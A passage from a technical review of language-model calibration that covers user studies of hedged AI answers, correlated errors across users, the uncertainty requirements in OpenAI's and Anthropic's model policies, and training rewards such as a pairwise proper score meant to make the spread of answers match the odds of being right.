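The better judgments didn't lead to better answers on the multiple-choice questions. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on an answer they doubted.

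*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two groups, half of the engine's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

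| | No AI | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy. General hedges made smaller differences that could be due to chance. People without the AI still did best, as expected given that the AI was wrong half the time.

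These results are weaker evidence for honest hedging than they appear, because the experimenters placed the hedges at random. Right and wrong answers were equally likely to be hedged, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate when the AI's answer had no hedge (73.6%) as when it had one (75.7%). The hedges apparently made people more careful with every answer, and a general warning might have done the same. With a more accurate assistant, random hedges would do less good and might do harm. In the group with general hedges, when the AI's answer was correct, people were right 95% of the time if it had no hedge and 83% if it had one.

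The last row of the table shows that people were less willing to use a system that hedged in the first person, even though the hedges made users more accurate. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to remove these hedges, which supports the worry that stated doubt is easy to lose.

More detailed displays of doubt don't necessarily make people more cautious. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with uncertainty shown for individual tokens, for relations or for the whole output. Average confidence in the model's responses was between 3.4 and 3.6 on a five-point scale in all four groups. But people who saw uncertainty for individual tokens agreed with the model more often, and were more confident in their own final answers than people who saw it for relations.

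### What readers make of several answers

An interface can also show users the variation directly. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants answered the question before reading and again afterwards, along with two other questions about the text.

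People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable than people who saw consistent ones did. One wrote that it "gave a different answer for each passage" and so couldn't be trusted. The two groups had similar average comprehension scores. After adjusting for how many of the passages were correct, Lee and colleagues found that conflict improved comprehension when people saw two passages but had no clear effect when they saw three. They suggest that three passages were too much to read closely, and some participants went with the majority.

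Conflict between passages also made people less likely to change their answer. Among those whose first answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 switched when there was only one passage or all the passages agreed. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer.

In the same data, 19 people began with the right answer and then saw only wrong passages, and 18 of them switched to the wrong answer. Among the 16 who began with the right answer and saw three passages, only one of them correct, 11 switched. These groups are small, and the experiment used a single question that most people couldn't answer unaided. Still, showing users several samples from a collapsed model could mislead them further, because they may take the repetition as confirmation.

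Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is more than about 90% accurate, and two otherwise. This rule does not depend on whether the model's samples agree on a particular question. An interface could instead show a second answer only when the samples conflict, so that users would have less to read when the samples agree.

### Moving the alternatives into one answer

After alignment, a model can also combine in one reply the views it previously spread across separate replies. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this shift accounts for much of the apparent loss of diversity. In the title, "distributional" refers to variety across samples, and "Overton" refers to a range of reasonable views in one reply.

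They drew five replies per question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. On 434 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth, the base model mostly took one side, while the chat model more often presented both. The chat model's replies were about 11 times longer. They were also more alike, with the overlap in vocabulary between two replies rising from 0.17 to 0.36. (Some of that rise may come from length, since longer texts share more common words.)

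Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the base and chat models' replies to 50 open-ended questions to find out whether anything useful had been lost. The chat model did leave out some of the base model's material, but most of that material came from replies that GPT-4 rated as unhelpful. In *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models*, Cheng, Tian and Xu also found that alignment does more than reduce variety. The link between token-level uncertainty and variety in meaning was nearly three times as strong in aligned models, after controlling for length and other factors.

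Both papers are about variety, which doesn't necessarily indicate errors. A disputed question can have several defensible answers, but there is only one right answer to which town Varley came from. For a factual question like this, a list of alternatives helps only if it includes the right answer, and "Hull or York" reads the same whether the odds are 60 to 40 or 95 to 5. The reply therefore needs to include the odds. It should also be short, because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without improving their judgment.

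Combined answers can also mislead automatic checks that rely on disagreement. If all ten samples read "probably Hull, possibly York", they fall into one meaning group, so the semantic entropy is 0 and the check would treat the model as certain, although every reply states the doubt. To measure uncertainty in a model trained to list alternatives, a developer has to extract the alternatives and their probabilities from the text.

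A model may be able to give helpful replies without losing as much variation between samples. Lake and colleagues also prompted the Llama base model with three worked examples, without training it further. On the disputed questions, this raised its helpfulness from 2.2 to 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for the chat model, while the overlap between replies rose only from 0.17 to 0.23. The study covers small models and two sets of English questions, so the trade-off may differ in today's much larger models.

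### When everyone gets the same mistake

Pooling people's judgments works well when their mistakes differ. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* describes research in which politically balanced groups of laypeople identified low-quality news sources almost as well as professional fact-checkers. The reasoning is that individual errors "will tend to cancel out when aggregated". If half of a group places Varley's death ten years too early and the other half places it ten years too late, the average is right, but averaging doesn't help if they all copy the same wrong date from an assistant.

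Varied answers also make mistakes easier to notice. If ten members of a local history society ask about Varley, and the model names one town 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, there is a 99% chance that at least two of them get different towns. They would notice only if they compared their answers, and they still wouldn't know which town was right. Using different companies' assistants would bring back some of the variety, but those models make many of the same errors.

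Whether this justifies giving some users the less likely answer depends on how harm grows with the number of people who are wrong. If 100 people rely on the answer about Varley and the assistant always answers Hull, there is a 40% chance that all 100 are wrong. If it varies its answers, about 40 people are wrong when the correct answer is Hull and about 60 when it is York. In the last column of the table, harm grows with the square of the number of people who are wrong, as it might if engineers at many firms copied the same faulty formula and their systems failed together.

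| What the assistant does | Average number wrong | Average harm, if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers Hull | 40 | 4,000 |
| Answers Hull to 60 people and York to 40 | 48 | 2,400 |
| Always answers Hull with a hedge, and a quarter of those misled find the right answer | 30 | 2,250 |

Varying the answers misleads more people on average but avoids misleading everyone at once. It is worse than always answering Hull without a hedge if harm is proportional to the number of people misled, but better if harm grows with the square of that number. Always answering Hull with a hedge is better than varying in both cases, provided that the hedge leads at least 23% of the people who would have been misled to correct the mistake.

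The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of whether that is realistic. On questions the AI got wrong, 67% of final answers were wrong in the group that saw no hedges, compared with 48% for answers with a first-person hedge (28% lower) and 52% for answers with a general hedge (22% lower). Both reductions are close to the threshold. People outside a study may check less often, but hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers might work better than random ones.

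This comparison assumes that the assistant's confidence matches its chance of being right. If training has made it fully confident in York, it will neither hedge nor vary its answers, and all 100 people will get the same wrong answer without a warning.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies ask their assistants to put doubt into words. OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to be "forthright about uncertainty or limitations" in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It also says that deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is a form of lying. These are defaults, and explicit instructions from a developer or user can override the rule against misleading people. The case for stated doubt relies on this candor, and a company that builds a product on the model may therefore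 be able to switch some of it off.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should have calibrated uncertainty and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. If Claude's confidence means how consistently it gives an answer, these two demands can conflict in the same way as calibration and faithfulness. The constitution also says that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes because they have the same weights.

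Models don't always follow a written policy. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. These are overall rates, not rates for expressing uncertainty, and the prompts were mostly simple everyday requests. Because the test grades one reply per prompt, it can check whether a model hedges when it should, but it can't measure how often the hedged answers are wrong or whether ten replies to the same question would agree.

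## Can training make the spread of answers follow the model's uncertainty?

Variation among a model's answers helps an auditor only if it is greatest on questions the model is likely to get wrong. Ordinary reward training removes this pattern, because a model gets the most reward by always giving its best guess. Developers can change the reward, but many of the changes they have tried make the answers more varied whether or not the model can answer the question.

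### Rewards that only add variety

The simplest change is an entropy bonus, which adds the entropy of the answers, times a weight *τ*, to the reward for being right. Suppose a group of questions looks alike to the model, and answer *a* is right on a fraction *q<sub>a</sub>* of them. After complete training, the model gives that answer with probability

$$p_a \propto e^{q_a/\tau}$$

No single weight gives the right odds on every question. On the craftsmen questions, where the first candidate is right 55% of the time, a weight of 0.5 gives it the correct share. On questions where the first candidate is right 99% of the time, the same weight gives it only 88%. A weight of 0.21 corrects this but raises the first candidate's share on the craftsmen questions to 62%. The bonus also raises the share of answers that are never right. If the model can also choose from 100 other towns that are never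 right, a weight of 0.5 lowers the first candidate's share on the craftsmen questions to 3%.

*CDE* (2025) limits this problem by giving a capped bonus to replies that the model assigns a low probability. The cap keeps the bonus from turning a penalty for a wrong reply into a reward. Among wrong replies, the most likely one gets the smallest bonus, which should help stop the model from repeating the same error. But the bonus depends on the probability of the text, so a model can also get it by wording a right answer unusually.

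Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which researchers at Meta published in 2025, instead changes which replies are paired for training. From a pool of replies to one prompt, it takes a rare, highly rated reply as the preferred one and a common, poorly rated reply as the rejected one. This suits stories and character descriptions, where many replies are good. On a factual question, it would discourage a common wrong answer only if the rating system gave that answer a low rating.

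Other researchers change the loss used to train on text. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) measured recall, which is how much of the range of real text a model covers. Raising the temperature often fails to improve recall, so they argue that developers should train for coverage first and then lower the temperature if they want more reliable text. They showed that three existing losses favor text to which the model already assigns high probability. One of them leaves out the least likely training examples. Their modified losses improved recall in most experiments. Better coverage could bring back answers that a model had stopped giving, but real text also contains popular misconceptions, and these losses don't depend on whether an answer is right.

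### A reward for pairs of answers

It is possible to derive a reward that does tie variety to uncertainty. Sample two answers, *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, independently, and pay the pair

$$R = 2\cdot\mathbb{1}[y_1 \text{ is right}] - \mathbb{1}[y_1 = y_2]$$

where "equal" means that the two answers have the same meaning. The first term has an average of twice the probability of the right answer. The second has an average of Σ*p<sub>a</sub>*², the chance that two draws match. Over a group of questions that look alike to the model, this gives

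$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 2\sum_a q_a p_a - \sum_a p_a^2 = \sum_a q_a^2 - \sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$$

Training can't change Σ*q<sub>a</sub>*², and the last sum is zero only when every answer's share equals its probability of being right. The reward is therefore a proper scoring rule. It is the Brier score in a form that developers can estimate from samples without computing probabilities.

The next table shows what the penalty for matching does, averaging over which answer comes first.

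| Two sampled answers | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2 | 1 |
| One right, one wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Both wrong, different | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong, the same | 0 | −1 |

Ordinary training gives two wrong answers the same reward whether or not they agree, which is why consistent errors persist. The penalty gives repeated errors the lowest reward. The following table gives the average reward on two groups of questions.

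| Share of the first candidate | First candidate right on 55 of 100 | First candidate right on 99 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 55% | **0.5050** | 0.5930 |
| 99% | 0.1178 | **0.9802** |
| 100% | 0.1000 | 0.9800 |

A model that always gives its first candidate loses most of the reward on the first group and almost none on the second. The incentive to keep the last percentage point of doubt is therefore very weak, and a small bias in the training method could remove that doubt. Losing it would matter little for finding errors, as long as the craftsmen questions stay near 55%.

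The developer also has to assign credit correctly. If training uses *R* to adjust only the probability of *y*<sub>1</sub>, it counts only half of the effect of matching, and the first candidate's share settles at 60% instead of 55%. Odds of 70 to 30 would produce shares of 90% and 10%. To fix this, the developer can give each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the share of the other samples that match it. An answer with odds *q<sub>a</sub>* and share *p<sub>a</sub>* then receives an average reward of *q<sub>a</sub>* − *p<sub>a</sub>*, which is negative whenever the model gives that answer too often.

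Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that if every question has a fixed answer and the model can fit the training data perfectly, a proper score and an ordinary correctness reward are both maximized by certainty in the right answer. A proper score preserves the odds only while the model can't tell the questions apart. A model that trains on the same 100 craftsmen long enough to memorize their towns will be certain about all of them, and it may become too certain about other craftsmen.

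### Where researchers have used it

The closest published use is in a small model that picks from a list of options. In the company report *this-that-model-1.0*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) give the same formula for any number of draws and use 32 per question. They apply it where the training data records only what happened after an action in a random environment. On 68 questions about geometry, their model had a Brier score of 0.042, compared with 0.133 for Jev, a commercial decision service. The test is small, and because training combined the pairwise score with other losses, the result doesn't show how much that score contributed.

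A related version replaces the second sample with the model's own probability for its answer, so the reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus that probability. *SanSi* (2026) compared this method with supervised training in three pairs of runs. The method had lower calibration error in every pair, averaging 0.076 compared with 0.093 for supervised training, and accuracy was about the same (71.7% and 72.0%). But *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the right option is known, a developer can apply the scoring rule directly to the model's probabilities and avoid the noise that sampling adds.

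The pairwise score is therefore most useful for written answers, where many wordings and chains of reasoning lead to the same final answer and nobody can add up all their probabilities. No published work appears to have tested it on open-ended questions with right and wrong answers.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, come nearest. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to draw from a distribution stated in the prompt, using GRPO and the reward

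$$A_i = 2\bigl(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\bigr)$$

where *q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the stated probability of the sampled outcome and *p̂*<sub>−*i*</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is its share among the other samples. Replacing *q* with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the pairwise reward. Asked to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model originally gave heads a probability of 68%, and after training 4%.

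This removed 79% of the sampling error beyond what chance would produce across most of the training distributions, and 36% on five types of distribution that the model hadn't trained on. The model's general knowledge barely changed, whereas supervised training on the same distributions lowered the score on the MMLU knowledge test by 10 percentage points. In a second experiment, the model trained on stated survey results and on draws from an urn, and its error also fell by 56–69% on prompts that left the probabilities out. A small model can therefore learn to spread its answers in given proportions, but proportions that reflect its own chance of being right are harder to learn because no prompt states them.

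An earlier method, GAPO, is similar but trains the model toward an even spread over the valid options. Arabi and colleagues note that it also counts each sample as matching itself, which biases its estimate of how common an answer is.

A developer training a reasoning model has to choose whether to score each chain of reasoning separately or the mixture of answers across chains. Suppose Hull and York are equally likely to be correct, and the model answers Hull with certainty after one chain and York with certainty after another. The answers split evenly, as they should, but the model is badly overconfident after each chain. The pairwise reward scores the mixture, which suits a check that samples several chains. Gao and colleagues score each chain separately, using the model's probabilities for the listed options after it has finished reasoning, because a user who gets one reply never sees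 the mixture.

This was tested on four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and compared with GRPO followed by temperature scaling. On a harder version of MMLU, the share of questions the models could answer with a 20% error rate rose by 12 to 38 percentage points, assuming an ideal threshold. When the models judged whether proposed solutions to mathematics problems were right, error ranking could improve while overall accuracy fell.

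Matching has to be judged differently for numbers, because 1791 is a better guess than 1850 if Varley was born in 1790. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) scores a group of numerical answers with the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score that takes distance into account. Each answer's reward is the amount by which the group's score would fall without it.

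The pairwise score is also useful without training. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses two samples at a time to estimate the Brier score of a model that can't output probabilities. In the same way, an auditor could ask a commercial assistant each question twice, add one point for each right answer and subtract one if the answers match. The average over many questions measures both accuracy and how well the variation in answers reflects the assistant's uncertainty.

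### How GRPO can cancel the reward

GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from each sample's reward. With only two samples, both match or neither does, so the subtraction cancels the match penalty and leaves only the ordinary reward for being right. The bias shrinks as groups get larger. Arabi and colleagues proved that, with 64 samples, the resulting distribution differs from the target by at most 1.6 percentage points in total variation, the largest gap in the probability of any set of outcomes. By their formula, with eight samples and two candidate answers, target probabilities of 55% and 45% become about 56% and 44%, and 70% and 30% become about 73% and 27%. Any answer with a target probability above about 93% rises to 100%.

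Standard GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which is far more harmful here. Suppose that 80% of a large group of samples name the first candidate, and each sample's reward is 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the share of the group that gives the same answer.

| | First candidate's reward | Second candidate's reward | Gap | Gap after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
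| First is right | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Second is right | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Suppose the common answer has an 80% share. Before dividing by the standard deviation, it loses four times as much when it is wrong as it gains when it is right, so its share is stable only if it is right 80% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the loss and the gain equal. If the common answer is right 55% of the time, it now gains more often than it loses, and its share rises towards 100%, exactly as with an ordinary correctness reward.

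*Uncalibrated Reasoning*, published in August 2025, traced GRPO's overconfident stated probabilities to the same step. In its experiment on cells, dropping the division lowered the calibration error from 0.29 to 0.04 and raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.72. As the predictions moved above 50%, the rewards in a group varied more when the outcome was "no", so the division shrank the penalty for overconfidence. The experiment didn't measure the spread of answers, but the arithmetic above suggests leaving this step out when training on pairs.

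### Agreement for right answers, disagreement for wrong ones

Yu and colleagues trained the spread of answers to open-ended questions directly, with a method they call Calibration with Semantic Reward. The model answers a question eight times, and another language model judges which answers are right and which pairs mean the same. If *p̂* is the share of the other seven answers that agree with a given one, the calibration reward is *p̂* for a right answer and 1 − *p̂* for a wrong one. The total reward adds the usual point for being right:

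$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda\,\hat p & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda\,(1-\hat p) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The calibration reward doesn't work alone. Eight identical right answers earn an average of 1, but so do eight different wrong ones, so a model can get the full reward by making up a different answer each time. When Yu and colleagues removed the correctness reward, a Llama model's accuracy fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training questions.

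The weight *λ* rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At 0.8, a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, at least 1 compared with at most 0.8. At 1.2, a wrong answer that differs from the other samples can get 1.2, which is more than a right answer gets if few other samples agree with it. This would be a bad incentive early in training, when right answers are rare. The schedule hardly mattered, though. For the Qwen model, the final calibration error on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, was 0.115 with the main schedule and 0.118 with a constant weight of 1.

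The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without supporting text. They then tested the models on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, which contains web searches. The confidence score was *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *H* is the semantic entropy of 16 answers, so it equals 1 when all the answers agree. The table gives averages over the four question sets.

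| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 41.6% | 0.173 | 0.747 |
| Llama | Correctness only | 44.9% | 0.186 | 0.767 |
| Llama | With calibration reward | 43.0% | 0.108 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | None | 33.2% | 0.259 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Correctness only | 33.8% | 0.258 | 0.782 |
| Qwen | With calibration reward | 32.9% | 0.111 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | None | 42.9% | 0.201 | 0.743 |
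| Mistral | Correctness only | 44.3% | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Mistral | With calibration reward | 44.3% | 0.130 | 0.805 |

Calibration error fell by up to 57% and AUROC rose by up to 12%, while accuracy stayed within two percentage points of correctness-only training. The gains were largest on the training set, HotpotQA, where Llama's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.91, compared with a rise from 0.74 to 0.77 on Natural Questions. The gains also held in 23 of 24 comparisons using four other ways of turning the samples into a score, so the training changed the answers and didn't just suit one formula. Correctness-only training barely affected AUROC on average, perhaps because these models had already been through post-training.

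The absolute AUROCs are probably too high. Yu and colleagues counted a question as answered correctly only if at least half of the 16 answers were right. If the correct answer is Hull, and seven answers give Hull while the other nine each name a different town, a vote would choose Hull. But the question is still counted as wrong, so the high entropy appears to have predicted an error. This rule favors any score based on the spread of answers, both before and after training.

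### What this reward does to a 70/30 question

The calibration reward doesn't train the model to match its spread of answers to the odds. Suppose a group of similar questions has two candidate answers, the first is right 70% of the time, and *p* is the first candidate's share of the samples. When the first candidate is right, its samples earn *p*, the share that agree with them. The second candidate's samples earn the share that disagree with them, 1 − (1 − *p*), which is also *p*. When the second is right, both earn 1 − *p*. In a large group, the calibration reward therefore gives neither candidate an advantage, and the correctness reward pushes the first one's share to 100%. The group's average calibration reward is 0.3 + 0.4*p*, so a method that maximized this average directly would also push that share to 100%.

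With more candidates, the result depends on whether any answer is more likely right than wrong. At a weight of 1, and ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, an answer earns on average

$$1 - p_a(1 - 2q_a)$$

An answer with odds above 50% gets a reward above 1 no matter how common it becomes, so it replaces the others. If every answer has odds below 50%, each one's reward falls as it becomes more common, so the answers stay spread out. The table compares the best outcomes under the two rewards.

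| True odds | Yu and colleagues' reward | Pairwise proper score |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 70 / 30 |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 40 / 30 / 30 |
| 19, and nine answers at 9 each | 13, and nine at about 10 each | 19, and nine at 9 each |

In effect, this training separates questions that have a probable answer from those that don't. That is useful on HotpotQA, where the models got only about a quarter of the answers right. It would not help on the craftsmen questions, because the first candidate's 55% probability is enough to make the repeated answers to every question agree, including the 45 questions where they are wrong.

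### Ranking replies and listing alternatives

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, train a different signal, the average probability of the tokens in a single reply. Ordinary GRPO pushes equally hard on every pair of right and wrong replies to the same question, even if the model already gives the right reply a much higher probability. Their method pushes hardest on pairs where the wrong reply has the higher probability. On mathematics problems, it improved the ranking of right replies above wrong ones by up to 15% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy at least comparable to GRPO's.

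The method cannot address consistent errors, because a group of eight identical wrong answers contains no right reply to compare them with. To reduce noise, it also skips wrong replies to which the original model assigned a high probability, because their reasoning may be nearly right. Some of these skipped replies are probably the confident errors that a user most needs to catch.

Another option is to train a model to give several answers in one reply. In Puri, Damani and colleagues' *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a model lists three different answers after a single chain of reasoning and earns a point for each correct one. In a second version, the model also states its confidence in each answer, and the average squared error of these confidences is subtracted from its reward. This extends the RLCR reward to several answers. The table compares the first version with a model trained with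 an ordinary reward that answered three times.

| Test | Right answers per set, separate replies | Right answers per set, one list | First answer right, separate | First answer right, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.79 | 50% | 42% |
| Questions with evidence removed | 0.17 | 0.27 | 19% | 19% |
| Programming | 0.98 | 1.35 | 29% | 49% |

The lists contained more right answers, and on medical questions they used 43% fewer tokens than three replies. But in that test, the first answer on the list was right less often than a single reply from the ordinary model.

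The stated confidences were well calibrated for the first medical diagnosis, with an error of only 0.01, but poorly calibrated on the questions with missing evidence. The error there was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model that gave one answer and one confidence. Fewer than 30% of the lists for these questions contained the right answer, but the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, when they should have left some probability for "none of these". Puri and colleagues found that training didn't remove this tendency.

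### Learning from two answers to the same question

Even a spread that matches the odds doesn't show why the answers vary. A model may name York 60% of the time because it doesn't know where Varley came from, or because the question was "Name a town in Yorkshire" and 60% of people would say York. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, separate these cases by training a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second after seeing the first. If seeing the first answer improves the second prediction, the model was missing some knowledge.

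Suppose the model gives York 60% and Hull 40% in both cases. Two reliable reference books will name the same town for Varley, so after seeing "York" in one, the model should be almost certain of finding York in the other. Two people naming a Yorkshire town choose independently, so the first answer shouldn't change the model's prediction for the second.

| Question | Chance that the first answer is York | Chance that both are York | Both, if independent | Difference |
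|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did Varley come from? | 60% | 60% | 36% | 24 points |
| Name a town in Yorkshire | 60% | 36% | 36% | 0 |

The difference is the variance of the true probability, given what the model knows. For Varley, that probability is either 0 or 1, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Johnson and colleagues proved that a model that uses the first answer whenever it helps also correctly estimates how far its probabilities may be from the truth. These estimates can be used to detect wrong answers with high probability.

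The method is hard to apply because it needs two independent answers to each training question, and most text supplies only one. If one web page copied its answer from another, the match would look like confirmation and teach the model to be too confident. The experiments covered ambiguous images, an artificial language task and navigation with a partial view, so the method has not yet been shown to work for a chat assistant.

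### What a matching spread costs

A model that gives each answer as often as its probability gives some users a less likely answer, so its single replies are less accurate than its best guess. The loss is 12 percentage points when two answers have probabilities of 70% and 30%, and about one point at 99% and 1%. It never exceeds 25 points, and approaches that only when the top answer has a probability of about 50% and the rest is spread over many other answers.

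For short answers, a low temperature avoids most of this loss, but long reasoning needs a majority vote over several samples, each a complete chain of reasoning. With two possible answers at odds of 70 to 30, a vote over five samples is right 63% of the time, and a vote over 11 is right 67% of the time. If ordinary reward training has narrowed the model to its best guess, a single chain is right 70% of the time, but repeated answers no longer reveal the 30% chance of error.
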